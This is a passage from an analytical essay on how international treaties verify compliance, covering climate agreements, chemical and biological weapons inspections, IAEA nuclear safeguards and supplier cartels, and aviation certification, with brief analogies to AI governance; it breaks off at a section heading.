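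The comparison is imperfect because Kigali came two decades later, when substitutes were better, and mainly targets refrigerants that companies make to sell. The comparison does show that a treaty's design matters even when the gases are the same. But it gives no reason to think that the Montreal design would work for carbon dioxide, because HFCs, like CFCs, come from a small industry with replacements to sell. Barrett similarly doubts that a general trade ban over carbon emissions would be credible or legitimate. He would regulate separate gases and industries in separate agreements, each with enforcement suited to it.

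### Climate cooperation in 2026

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced Kyoto's negotiated limits with plans that each government writes for itself. Nearly every country joined, but the agreement has no penalty for missing a target. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Barrett objects that countries can still benefit from other countries' cuts without making their own. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026, and that month President Trump announced that it would also leave the 1992 convention.

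Most other countries have stayed. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the November climate conference in Antalya, counts 167 parties with new national plans. If governments fully carry out their current plans, the world will warm by about 2.6°C, compared with more than 4°C in some projections made before the agreement. The agreed goal is to stay well below 2°C.

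The European Union has meanwhile started using trade measures of its own. Since 1 January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser and a few other goods have owed a charge for the carbon dioxide released in making them. The charge follows the price of permits in the EU's emissions market, and importers can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad. It starts low because European producers still receive most of their permits free, and will reach its full level in 2034, when the free permits end.

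The charge protects European companies from competitors that pay nothing for their emissions. Fear of such competition helped turn the Senate against Kyoto, and the EU has addressed that fear without giving up its emissions limits. China and India call the charge protectionist. Barrett anticipated both its use and its weaknesses in 2008. A border tax can stop production from moving abroad, but it leaves other countries free to benefit from European cuts. It is also hard to calculate, because making two identical steel beams in the same country may cause very different emissions.

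Europe's border charge on carbon gives exporters' governments a reason to price carbon themselves and keep the revenue. Türkiye passed a law in 2025 to set up an emissions market. But most of the steel and cement that China makes stays in China, so the European charge puts far less pressure on it than Montreal's trade ban put on countries that needed CFCs. In *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, Barrett and his co-authors propose a middle course of separate agreements for single industries, in which only countries that accept the limits get access to the others' markets.

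## Inspecting the chemical and biological industries

The ozone and climate treaties relied mainly on governments' own reports of what their companies did. In the 1990s governments proposed a more intrusive check for chemical and biological weapons, sending foreign inspectors into private factories. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997, adopted such inspections and has 193 parties. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but gives its parties no means of checking on each other. An attempt to add some failed, and the United States rejected the proposed protocol in July 2001. Companies in both industries feared that inspectors would expose their trade secrets.

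### How the chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, keeping or using any toxic chemical as a weapon. It could not ban the chemicals themselves, because industry needs many of them. Phosgene, a gas that killed soldiers in the First World War, is now a raw material for plastics. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much civilian use they have. A fourth group covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals. Its purpose is to identify factories capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients, according to the American *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*.

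The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs the inspections. It carried out 200 at industrial sites in 39 countries in 2025, according to the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Group | Examples | Yearly output a plant must declare | Trade with non-parties | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Almost any | None allowed | 11 |
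| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and ballpoint ink | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | None allowed since 2000 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | Buyer's government must certify peaceful use | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some types | No limit | 130 |

Companies report to their own government each year, and governments report to the OPCW. *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, also requires governments to break down their imports and exports of Schedule 2 chemicals by country. OPCW staff can then compare one country's reported sales with another's reported purchases. Inspectors visit some sites to check that the plants match their declarations and that nobody is making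 Schedule 1 chemicals there. The OPCW picks Schedule 3 sites at random, according to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists.

More than 4,000 plants in the fourth group are open to inspection, so at 130 visits a year the average plant would wait about 30 years for one. In the repeated game described earlier, inspections with a 30-year detection lag would deter only a state that valued next year's payoffs at 98 percent or more of this year's. Routine visits are not enough to enforce the treaty on their own. Governments also rely on their intelligence agencies, and the trade rules make it harder to buy ingredients unnoticed.

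### What a firm may hide

American companies were nervous about these inspections. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* lists the loss of trade secrets first among their concerns, followed by legal liability, effects on trade and the cost of compliance.

The treaty has fairly detailed rules to address the worry about secrets. Its annex on confidential information is as binding as the main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. Inspectors must keep what they learn secret, and the host's staff take any photographs the inspectors want. When inspectors analyse a sample on site, they can set the instrument to show only whether a listed chemical is present. The US bureau BIS, which also controls chip exports, advises firms to identify their confidential business information before an inspection.

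Challenge inspections have the most elaborate rules. Any party may demand one at any site in another party's territory, declared or not, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. To protect a firm's secrets, the accused government may cover equipment, shut down computers, remove papers and let inspectors into only some of the rooms, chosen at random. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hid has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

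The United States then loosened the rules for itself. The Senate barred samples from leaving the country for analysis, and a 1998 law lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security.

### Why American industry wanted the treaty

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made most of the United States' basic industrial chemicals, had advised American negotiators since the 1980s. Companies in several countries hosted trial inspections before the treaty text was final. The association wanted the public not to associate its members with chemical weapons, and it expected most affected plants to do little more than fill in a short form.

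It also had exports to protect. If the United States stayed out of the treaty, its closest allies would have to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with American companies from 2000. The association, which had an interest in a high figure, estimated that its industry could lose up to $600 million a year in exports. That was only about 1 percent of the roughly $60 billion of chemicals the country exported each year, but inspections would also cost the industry little, so even a modest loss could outweigh that cost. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, the restriction gave companies a commercial reason to want their government to join.

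Party politics could easily have stopped the United States from ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention. American negotiators worked on the treaty under Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate in 1993. Supporters gave up on a vote in September 1996 because they expected to lose. Jesse Helms, the Republican chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, argued that the worst governments would stay out or cheat, while foreign inspectors would spy on American companies. His warning about spying was hard to sustain because the companies he wanted to protect were asking for the treaty. On 24 April 1997, five days before the treaty entered into force, the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted in favour.

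### Attacks by Syria and Russia

Parties have since destroyed every stockpile they declared, about 72,000 tonnes in all. The United States finished last, in 2023, after spending tens of billions of dollars. No party has withdrawn. By the definition used here, the convention has held, but two parties have used chemical weapons while members.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avert American air strikes after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. President Assad's government gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it hid part of its programme and kept attacking with chlorine and sarin. OPCW staff have raised 26 doubts about Syria's declarations since 2014 and had resolved only seven by March 2026, even though the government that replaced Assad is cooperating. In January inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders,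 but officials told them the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard a month earlier.

Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its entire chemical weapons stockpile. Six months later, Novichok, a Russian nerve agent, almost killed a former Russian spy in England. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that Britain imposed sanctions on seven scientists and two laboratories in July 2026 over that attack and the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Five European governments had concluded in February that Navalny died from epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. The OPCW has also confirmed that a riot-control gas, which the treaty bans in warfare, was present on the battlefield in Ukraine. In a letter published by Erath (2026) in *Time To Fund the OPCW*, arms-control experts put the number of reported Russian attacks at almost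 14,000, though no international body has checked most of these reports.

None of these attacks depended on hiding weapons in an ordinary commercial factory, so visits to declared civilian plants would not have prevented them. Challenge inspections could reach secret military sites, but no government has ever asked for one. A government that did might have to reveal its intelligence and might face a retaliatory request. If the inspectors found nothing because the evidence had been moved, the suspect would look innocent. The OPCW's staff cannot start such inspections themselves. When allegations arose over Sudan's civil war, the director-general told member states that his office had "no authority to act on its own initiative".

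The inspections now face a simpler threat, a lack of money. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported in November that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid, and that it would pause operations in December. Erath attributes the missing payment to Washington's general scepticism about international organisations, not to hostility towards the OPCW in particular. The unpaid $17 million is a tiny fraction of what the United States spent on destroying its own chemical weapons. A government can evidently weaken a treaty by withholding its dues, without the publicity of withdrawing.

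### The biological protocol

In January 1995 governments began negotiating how to check compliance with the ban on biological weapons. In March 2001 Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat chairing the talks, circulated a compromise text of about 210 pages. It borrowed the structure of the chemical weapons treaty but required less.

Each government would have declared its biodefence programmes (research on protecting people against germ weapons), its highest-security laboratories, and certain sites that worked with dangerous microbes or made vaccines. Inspectors would have visited randomly chosen declared sites, giving two weeks' notice and staying at most two days. The host government would have decided how much they saw. A separate procedure would have covered unclear declarations. A party that suspected a violation could have requested a full investigation. If the investigation concerned a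 particular facility, a majority of the new organisation's council would have had to approve it.

American drug companies opposed the random visits. Their trade association, PhRMA, argued that visitors could learn which products a firm was developing and how it made them, and that a visit could by itself make the public suspect a firm of making weapons. It wanted inspectors to come only when there was evidence of a violation. Some companies had already received such visits, including Pfizer, where Russian officials toured two sites in 1994 under an arrangement between Russia, Britain and the United States.

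On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not accept the text and that no amendment could fix it. He said the text would not help verify compliance or deter governments that wanted biological weapons. He also said it would put biodefence work and confidential business information at risk, and could weaken the export controls that the United States and its allies used to keep dangerous materials from suspect countries. The talks broke up that summer.

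### Was confidentiality the real obstacle?

Chemical companies also had trade secrets, yet they accepted a stricter regime than the one the drug companies refused. The comparison is not entirely fair to the drug companies, because the secret of a biological drug can be a living organism, and a competitor who obtained a few cells could grow more. But the 2001 text let the visited government control access, so it could have kept visitors away from the cells. Drug companies that synthesised chemicals in bulk were also already subject to OPCW inspections.

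Biological laboratories are harder to inspect than chemical plants because a legitimate laboratory and a weapons laboratory can look alike. Both treaties ban materials according to their intended purpose. Inspectors can infer a good deal about that purpose from a chemical's identity and quantity, since no peaceful use requires a tonne of sarin. But a laboratory that tests anthrax vaccines needs live anthrax, a small sample can grow into a large one within days, and staff can sterilise the equipment afterwards. To judge what the work was for, an inspector would need research plans and production records, which companies want to keep confidential. The same difficulty arises when outsiders test AI models.

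Washington called the visits too weak to catch cheats and too intrusive for companies. Both can be true only if no level of access would expose a weapons programme and also protect a firm's secrets. Inspections in Iraq suggest that this was too pessimistic. The Iraqi government presented a germ-weapons plant at Al Hakam as an animal-feed factory, and United Nations inspectors could not disprove this by looking at it. They made progress by tracing imports of growth medium, the food on which laboratories grow bacteria, and found far more than Iraqi hospitals could have used. Iraq admitted to a weapons programme in July 1995. However, the inspectors had four years and much wider powers than the protocol would have given anyone. European supporters of the protocol wanted to make cheating harder and riskier, and did not promise proof.

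Chemical exporters also stood to lose sales under the trade ban if the United States refused to join. The protocol had no comparable penalty, so a drug company that opposed it risked nothing if it failed. I find no sign that a better confidentiality clause alone would have changed that.

The change of president from Bill Clinton to George W. Bush mattered less than it seems. Clinton's officials had favoured a protocol in principle but resisted random visits, and Bush's were openly hostile to the draft. In December 2009 the Obama administration, which was much friendlier to arms control than Bush's, told the other parties that it would not revive the negotiations either. Republicans had not uniformly opposed inspections, since more than half of their senators had voted for the chemical treaty. The Bush administration probably determined how abruptly the talks ended, but American doubts about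 verification continued after it left office.

The US government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had built a small germ plant from commercially available equipment, to see whether terrorists could do the same, and that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called the projects defensive, but other governments might have disagreed, and declarations and visits would have drawn attention to them. Mahley had cited the risks to both biodefence and business.

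Drug companies were therefore genuinely concerned about confidentiality, and their concern was convenient for the government, which had other reasons to refuse. Competitiveness contributed to the refusal, so the case gives the crowding-out claim some support. Fearon's point about enforcement fits the case better, since American officials did not believe cheating could be detected under the agreement.

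### Biological verification in 2026

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The offer surprised specialists after more than two decades of American reluctance. Analysts such as Fluegel (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment, sketched ways AI might help.

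The government did little to follow this up. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on a blog about chemical and biological disarmament, notes that the government published no plan and submitted no paper to that December's talks in Geneva. It held a lunchtime event there instead. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said that AI could "possibly" support verification eventually but gave no details, and he did not mention AI when he returned to verification at the end of his remarks.

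Software might compare trade records, publications and declarations faster than inspectors did by hand in Iraq, but governments have no duty to supply the data it needs. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* concludes that AI cannot create a verification regime the parties have not agreed to, though it could help them collect and interpret information.

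The formal talks are moving slowly. A working group of the parties has been discussing how to strengthen the convention since 2023. In February 2026 it broadly agreed that the parties' 2027 review conference should set up another group on compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026). The United States wanted that group to look only at the ban on developing, making and keeping weapons and the duty to destroy them, while many delegations wanted a wider scope. In August American delegates questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Export controls remain in dispute, as they were in 2001. Some governments want easier access to materials and technology, and others are determined to keep the right to refuse it, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are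 Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

In September, Dario Amodei suggested to the Security Council a narrow ban on AI-made biological weapons. The 1972 convention already forbids such weapons however they are designed, so a new ban would add little without the checks that governments have failed to agree on since 1995. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement of this kind as "disconnected from reality".

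The working group holds its last session from 7 to 11 December 2026. Delegates had settled more than 90 percent of the draft report by late August, but the group decides by consensus, and Russia and Iran have objected repeatedly. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference that created the group, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

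## Nuclear safeguards and the competition to sell reactors

Peaceful and military work are hard to tell apart in the nuclear industry too. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, and that plutonium can also be used in bombs. Governments still agreed to let inspectors into this industry while their companies competed to sell reactors abroad.

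### Who gives up what first

The first attempt at international control of nuclear technology failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and license and inspect the rest. American advisers had concluded that inspectors alone could not police competing national industries. Baruch added that violators should face guaranteed punishment, which no country could use its Security Council veto to escape.

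The order of the steps mattered as much as their content. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the few it had only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. A convention would first ban nuclear weapons and require states to destroy their stocks within three months, and control would follow.

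Each order would have put all the early risk on one side. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. This was a commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes, because the Soviet Union had no assurance that the United States would later give up its bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way to check whether other countries were building them.

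Soviet officials also objected to losing the veto. They said that letting an authority with a pro-American majority decide where reactors were built would be interference in their economy. In December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not proceed without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Stalin had ordered a crash programme four years earlier, so a better sequence of steps might not have stopped him.

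### Access in return for restraint

After 1949 the United States no longer had a nuclear monopoly to protect, and sharing reactors became a way to win friends. President Eisenhower proposed an international agency for peaceful nuclear technology in 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, made this exchange a general bargain among its members.

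The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other parties renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits parties to sharing it, and Article VI obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Proposals to offer countries access to AI in return for accepting limits follow the same pattern.

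The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### How inspectors count nuclear material

IAEA safeguards are the checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. They begin with bookkeeping. Each government reports how much uranium and plutonium every plant holds, receives and ships. Inspectors then compare the books with what they find, using this balance:

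material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Nuclear inspectors weigh containers, take samples, and leave seals and cameras so that they do not have to measure everything again on the next visit. Some proposals for AI would have inspectors count chips in much the same way.

The IAEA measures possible losses of nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a first bomb, allowing for waste. It also sets a goal for how quickly inspectors should detect the loss of one significant quantity, with less time allowed for material that needs less work before it can go into a weapon.

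| Material | One significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

In the repeated game described earlier, a detection lag as short as one month would deter even a government that placed almost no value on the next year, provided that discovery led to a real loss.

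The goals are hard to meet at large plants by measuring material alone. A plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, about 1 percent of it plutonium, handles 8,000 kg of plutonium. If the measurements have a standard error of 1 percent, the yearly balance is uncertain by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. For inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a theft, with no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about 3.3 times that amount would have to be missing, or 264 kg, enough for about 33 bombs. The IAEA therefore takes balances more often at such plants and relies heavily on cameras, seals and continuous monitoring.

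### Industrial secrets and Euratom's inspectors

West Germany and Japan, which had promising nuclear industries but no nuclear weapons, worried that inspectors would pass designs to their competitors. American and British companies would escape inspection because their governments had the right to nuclear weapons. Franz Josef Strauss, the West German finance minister, compared the draft NPT with the Treaty of Versailles. In December 1967 President Johnson tried to answer the complaint by offering to open American civilian plants to IAEA inspection. Britain made a similar offer.

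The standard safeguards agreement, negotiated in 1970 and 1971, has detailed protections for companies. Inspectors may ask only for the information they need and must keep it confidential. A government can show them a sensitive design on its own premises without handing over a copy. Routine inspections take place at "strategic points" agreed in advance, and a government may turn down individual inspectors. These limits made the system acceptable to industry but also kept inspectors away from anything a government had not declared.

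Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, was a harder problem. It already had its own inspectors, who could enter plants in every member state. The five members without nuclear weapons (Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany) did not want the IAEA to replace them, partly because IAEA staff included people from the Soviet bloc. The sixth member, France, had refused to sign the NPT, so ordinary IAEA inspections would also have divided the Community by applying to the other five but not to France.

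The two organisations settled the matter in an agreement signed in April 1973. Euratom kept its inspectors, and the IAEA would verify their findings, often by observing them at work, and could make its own measurements. The five countries ratified the NPT together in May 1975. Japan asked for comparable treatment and ratified in 1976. The arrangement was clumsy, and the two inspectorates argued over duplicated work until they agreed to share the work in 1992.

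Commercial fears therefore delayed ratification by several years, but careful drafting could resolve them. They resurfaced in 2004, when Brazil put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it had to protect its technology. The IAEA accepted a compromise that let inspectors see the pipes and valves around the centrifuges. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist employed by a Dutch subcontractor, committed the worst known theft of enrichment secrets, which did not involve inspectors. He took centrifuge designs home in the 1970s and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant.

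### The sales that nearly broke the system

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, using heavy water from the United States, both provided for peaceful purposes. India called the test a peaceful explosion. It had not joined the NPT, so the test did not violate the treaty. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days, and other exporters had to consider whether their own customers might also test a device.

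Reactor suppliers were competing hard in the mid-1970s. The rise in oil prices had convinced many governments that they needed reactors, and American companies dominated the market. To win orders, European sellers began to offer technology that Washington would not let American companies export. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant. Westinghouse, which was already building Brazil's first reactor, could not match the offer. Brazil was not a party to the NPT and had a military government. France was also arranging to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, which both had secret weapons programmes.

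The American government pressed its allies to give up sales of reprocessing plants. South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant in January 1976 under American pressure. France halted the Pakistani sale in 1978. West Germany refused to abandon its contract with Brazil, but in June 1977 it said it would export no more reprocessing plants, as France had done six months earlier. Brazil completed only one of the German reactors.

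In 1975 seven suppliers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) also began meeting privately in London. The group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had grown to 15 members when the IAEA published its guidelines in February 1978. Members agreed to sell listed nuclear goods only if the buyer promised not to use them for nuclear explosives, accepted IAEA safeguards on them and agreed to ask permission before reselling the most sensitive items. They also agreed to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

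### Why rival sellers accepted common limits

The sellers faced the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with more players. A seller that stopped offering reprocessing plants alone would lose orders, so each had a reason to want the others bound too.

The limits also cost suppliers little, because they made their money on reactors, which the guidelines still allowed them to sell. They had offered enrichment and reprocessing plants mostly to help win reactor orders. The United Arab Emirates later showed that a buyer could do without those plants. In 2009 it gave up enrichment and reprocessing in an agreement with the United States and ordered four reactors from South Korea.

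The small number of sellers helped, as did American leverage. European reactors depended heavily on enriched uranium from the United States, and South Korea depended on American troops. The Soviet Union was Washington's adversary in almost everything else, but it also did not want West Germany to spread bomb technology. Because the talks were private, governments could make concessions without appearing to surrender a national industry.

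The United States wanted members to sell only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities, but France and West Germany, its commercial rivals, refused. The group adopted that condition only in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme. The guidelines are not binding under international law, and each government applies them through its own export controls. The binding treaty has therefore depended for decades on a voluntary agreement among sellers.

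Countries outside the group saw it as a cartel. The NPT had promised them access to nuclear technology, but the group, which had not invited them to join, was now deciding which technology they could have. Their complaint had some merit, though nothing in Article IV obliges a particular country to sell a particular plant.

### Iraq, the Additional Protocol and the exception for India

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that it had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the IAEA visited about twice a year. On those visits, inspectors had accounted for all the material Iraq declared, but the weapons work took place in nearby buildings they had no routine right to enter.

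After the 1991 Gulf War, governments sought to correct the limits that negotiators had written into the 1971 agreement. The result was the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must also report activities such as uranium mining, fuel research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples that may reveal traces of enriched uranium. The host state may still protect commercial secrets. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and some states, including Brazil, have declined it.

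Sellers later weakened their own rules. In 2005 the United States offered India civilian nuclear trade, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was still making bombs. Washington wanted a partner against China, and American, French and Russian companies wanted the business. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, exempted India from its 1992 requirement of safeguards on all nuclear facilities. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted for days before giving in. India agreed to put its civilian reactors under safeguards and repeated its pledge not to test, but it kept other reactors outside.

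The exception rewarded a country for staying out, which is the opposite of what Barrett advises. It also gave others an argument for exceptions of their own. In 2010 China went ahead with two more reactors for Pakistan, claiming that an older contract covered them. The United States gained little commercially, since by 2025 no American company had built a reactor in India under the deal.

### Iran since June 2025

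On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran signed a deal in Cairo in September 2025 to resume inspections, then cancelled it in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

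Iran had about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when the first attack began. At 60 percent, that contains roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and needs only a little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. The IAEA aims to check such material every month, but by November 2026 it had not been able to check Iran's for almost a year and a half. The agency does not know where the uranium is, though satellite images have shown regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of it.

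One Iranian enrichment plant has never been inspected. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next morning, when the bombing started. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran told the IAEA that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The agency answers that nothing in the agreement allows a party to suspend it, and that no technical obstacle prevents a visit. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran's argument is legally weak, and it does not explain why Iran refuses to say where the uranium is. The argument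 is stronger politically, because Iran was under inspection when two nuclear-armed states bombed it, one of which has never joined the treaty.

The board waited more than a year before reporting Iran to the Security Council. The four Western governments behind the referral explained in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that this was to give Iran time to cooperate. On 9 September 2026, the board voted for the referral by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against it. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the council unlikely, since both countries have a veto there and UN sanctions on Iran had already returned in 2025. Baruch had wanted to remove the veto in such cases.

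Inspectors detected Iran's refusal immediately, but the other parties could not agree on a response. Those who acted alone used force, which ended most of the inspections.

### The 2026 review and the treaty's survival

The parties review the NPT every five years. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 failed to agree on a final document, as the previous two had. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that American diplomats insisted on keeping a line in the draft that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", and that Iran rejected the line and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia did so in 2022 over Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

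The five nuclear powers disagreed on most issues, but Flatoff and Kimball report that they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The last remaining limit on their arsenals, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, had already expired. Many other parties were angry. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the nuclear powers were wrong to assume that others would keep their promises if the nuclear powers did not keep their own. She added that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's legal obligations remain in force whatever happens at a review.

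By the definition used here, the treaty has held. Nearly every state belongs, only one has left, and most parties without nuclear weapons have kept their promise not to acquire them, even when they had the industry to break it. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s; nine have it today. This is partly because American protection gave West Germany, Japan and South Korea less need for a bomb, and American threats stopped some projects outright. But without inspections, each of these countries would have had more trouble showing its neighbours that it had stopped.

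States stay in the NPT partly because leaving alarms other governments. A state that gives the required three months' notice invites sanctions, loses suppliers and may frighten its neighbours into starting their own nuclear programmes. The treaty can therefore survive being unfair, but resentment makes it hard to improve. States that feel cheated over disarmament see little reason to make the Additional Protocol compulsory, and any party can block a consensus document. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026), Kimball's editorial on the conference, describes strong verbal support for the treaty but weak follow-through.

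A country that has already suffered most of the consequences of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) could still decide to leave. Iran is under sanctions and has been bombed, and in November its members of parliament debated quitting the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

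## Aircraft safety certification

The American company Boeing and the European company Airbus make most of the world's large passenger jets, and their governments have fought over subsidies for decades. Yet the American and European aviation authorities rely on mutual recognition, an arrangement in which one authority accepts another's tests or certificates in place of its own. That arrangement survived both the subsidy dispute and an American certification failure that preceded 346 deaths.

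### How a foreign aircraft gets permission to fly

An airliner needs two approvals. A type certificate covers the design, and the authority in the manufacturer's home country normally issues it first. A certificate of airworthiness covers one particular aircraft, and the country that registers the aircraft issues it.

The Chicago Convention of 1944, which now has 193 parties, covers the second approval. Article 33, quoted in *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence* from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), obliges parties to recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness if the requirements behind them are "equal or above the minimum standards" set by ICAO, a United Nations agency. A Kenyan airline can therefore fly its own jet to Paris without asking French engineers to certify it again.

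Article 33 does not oblige a country to accept a foreign design for its own airlines. Before a French airline can register a Boeing, the European authority has to approve the type, a step called validation. A government could protect its own manufacturer by delaying validation of a rival's aircraft.

The reliability of a safety certificate depends on the authority that issued it. Since 1999 ICAO has audited whether governments have adequate aviation laws and enough trained inspectors, and whether they fix the problems they find. It publishes the results but cannot ground an airline, so the penalties come from countries with large markets. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates foreign authorities. If one falls short, its country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. Mexico was under this restriction from May 2021 to September 2023.

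The EU bans individual airlines and sometimes every airline from a country. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the EU banned Angola's national airline in 2007 and every other Angolan carrier in 2008. The EU let the national airline return under restrictions in 2009 and took it off the list of restricted airlines in 2019. Airlines have a reason to want a strong regulator, because they can all lose business if their country's regulator is weak.

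### The agreement between the United States and the EU

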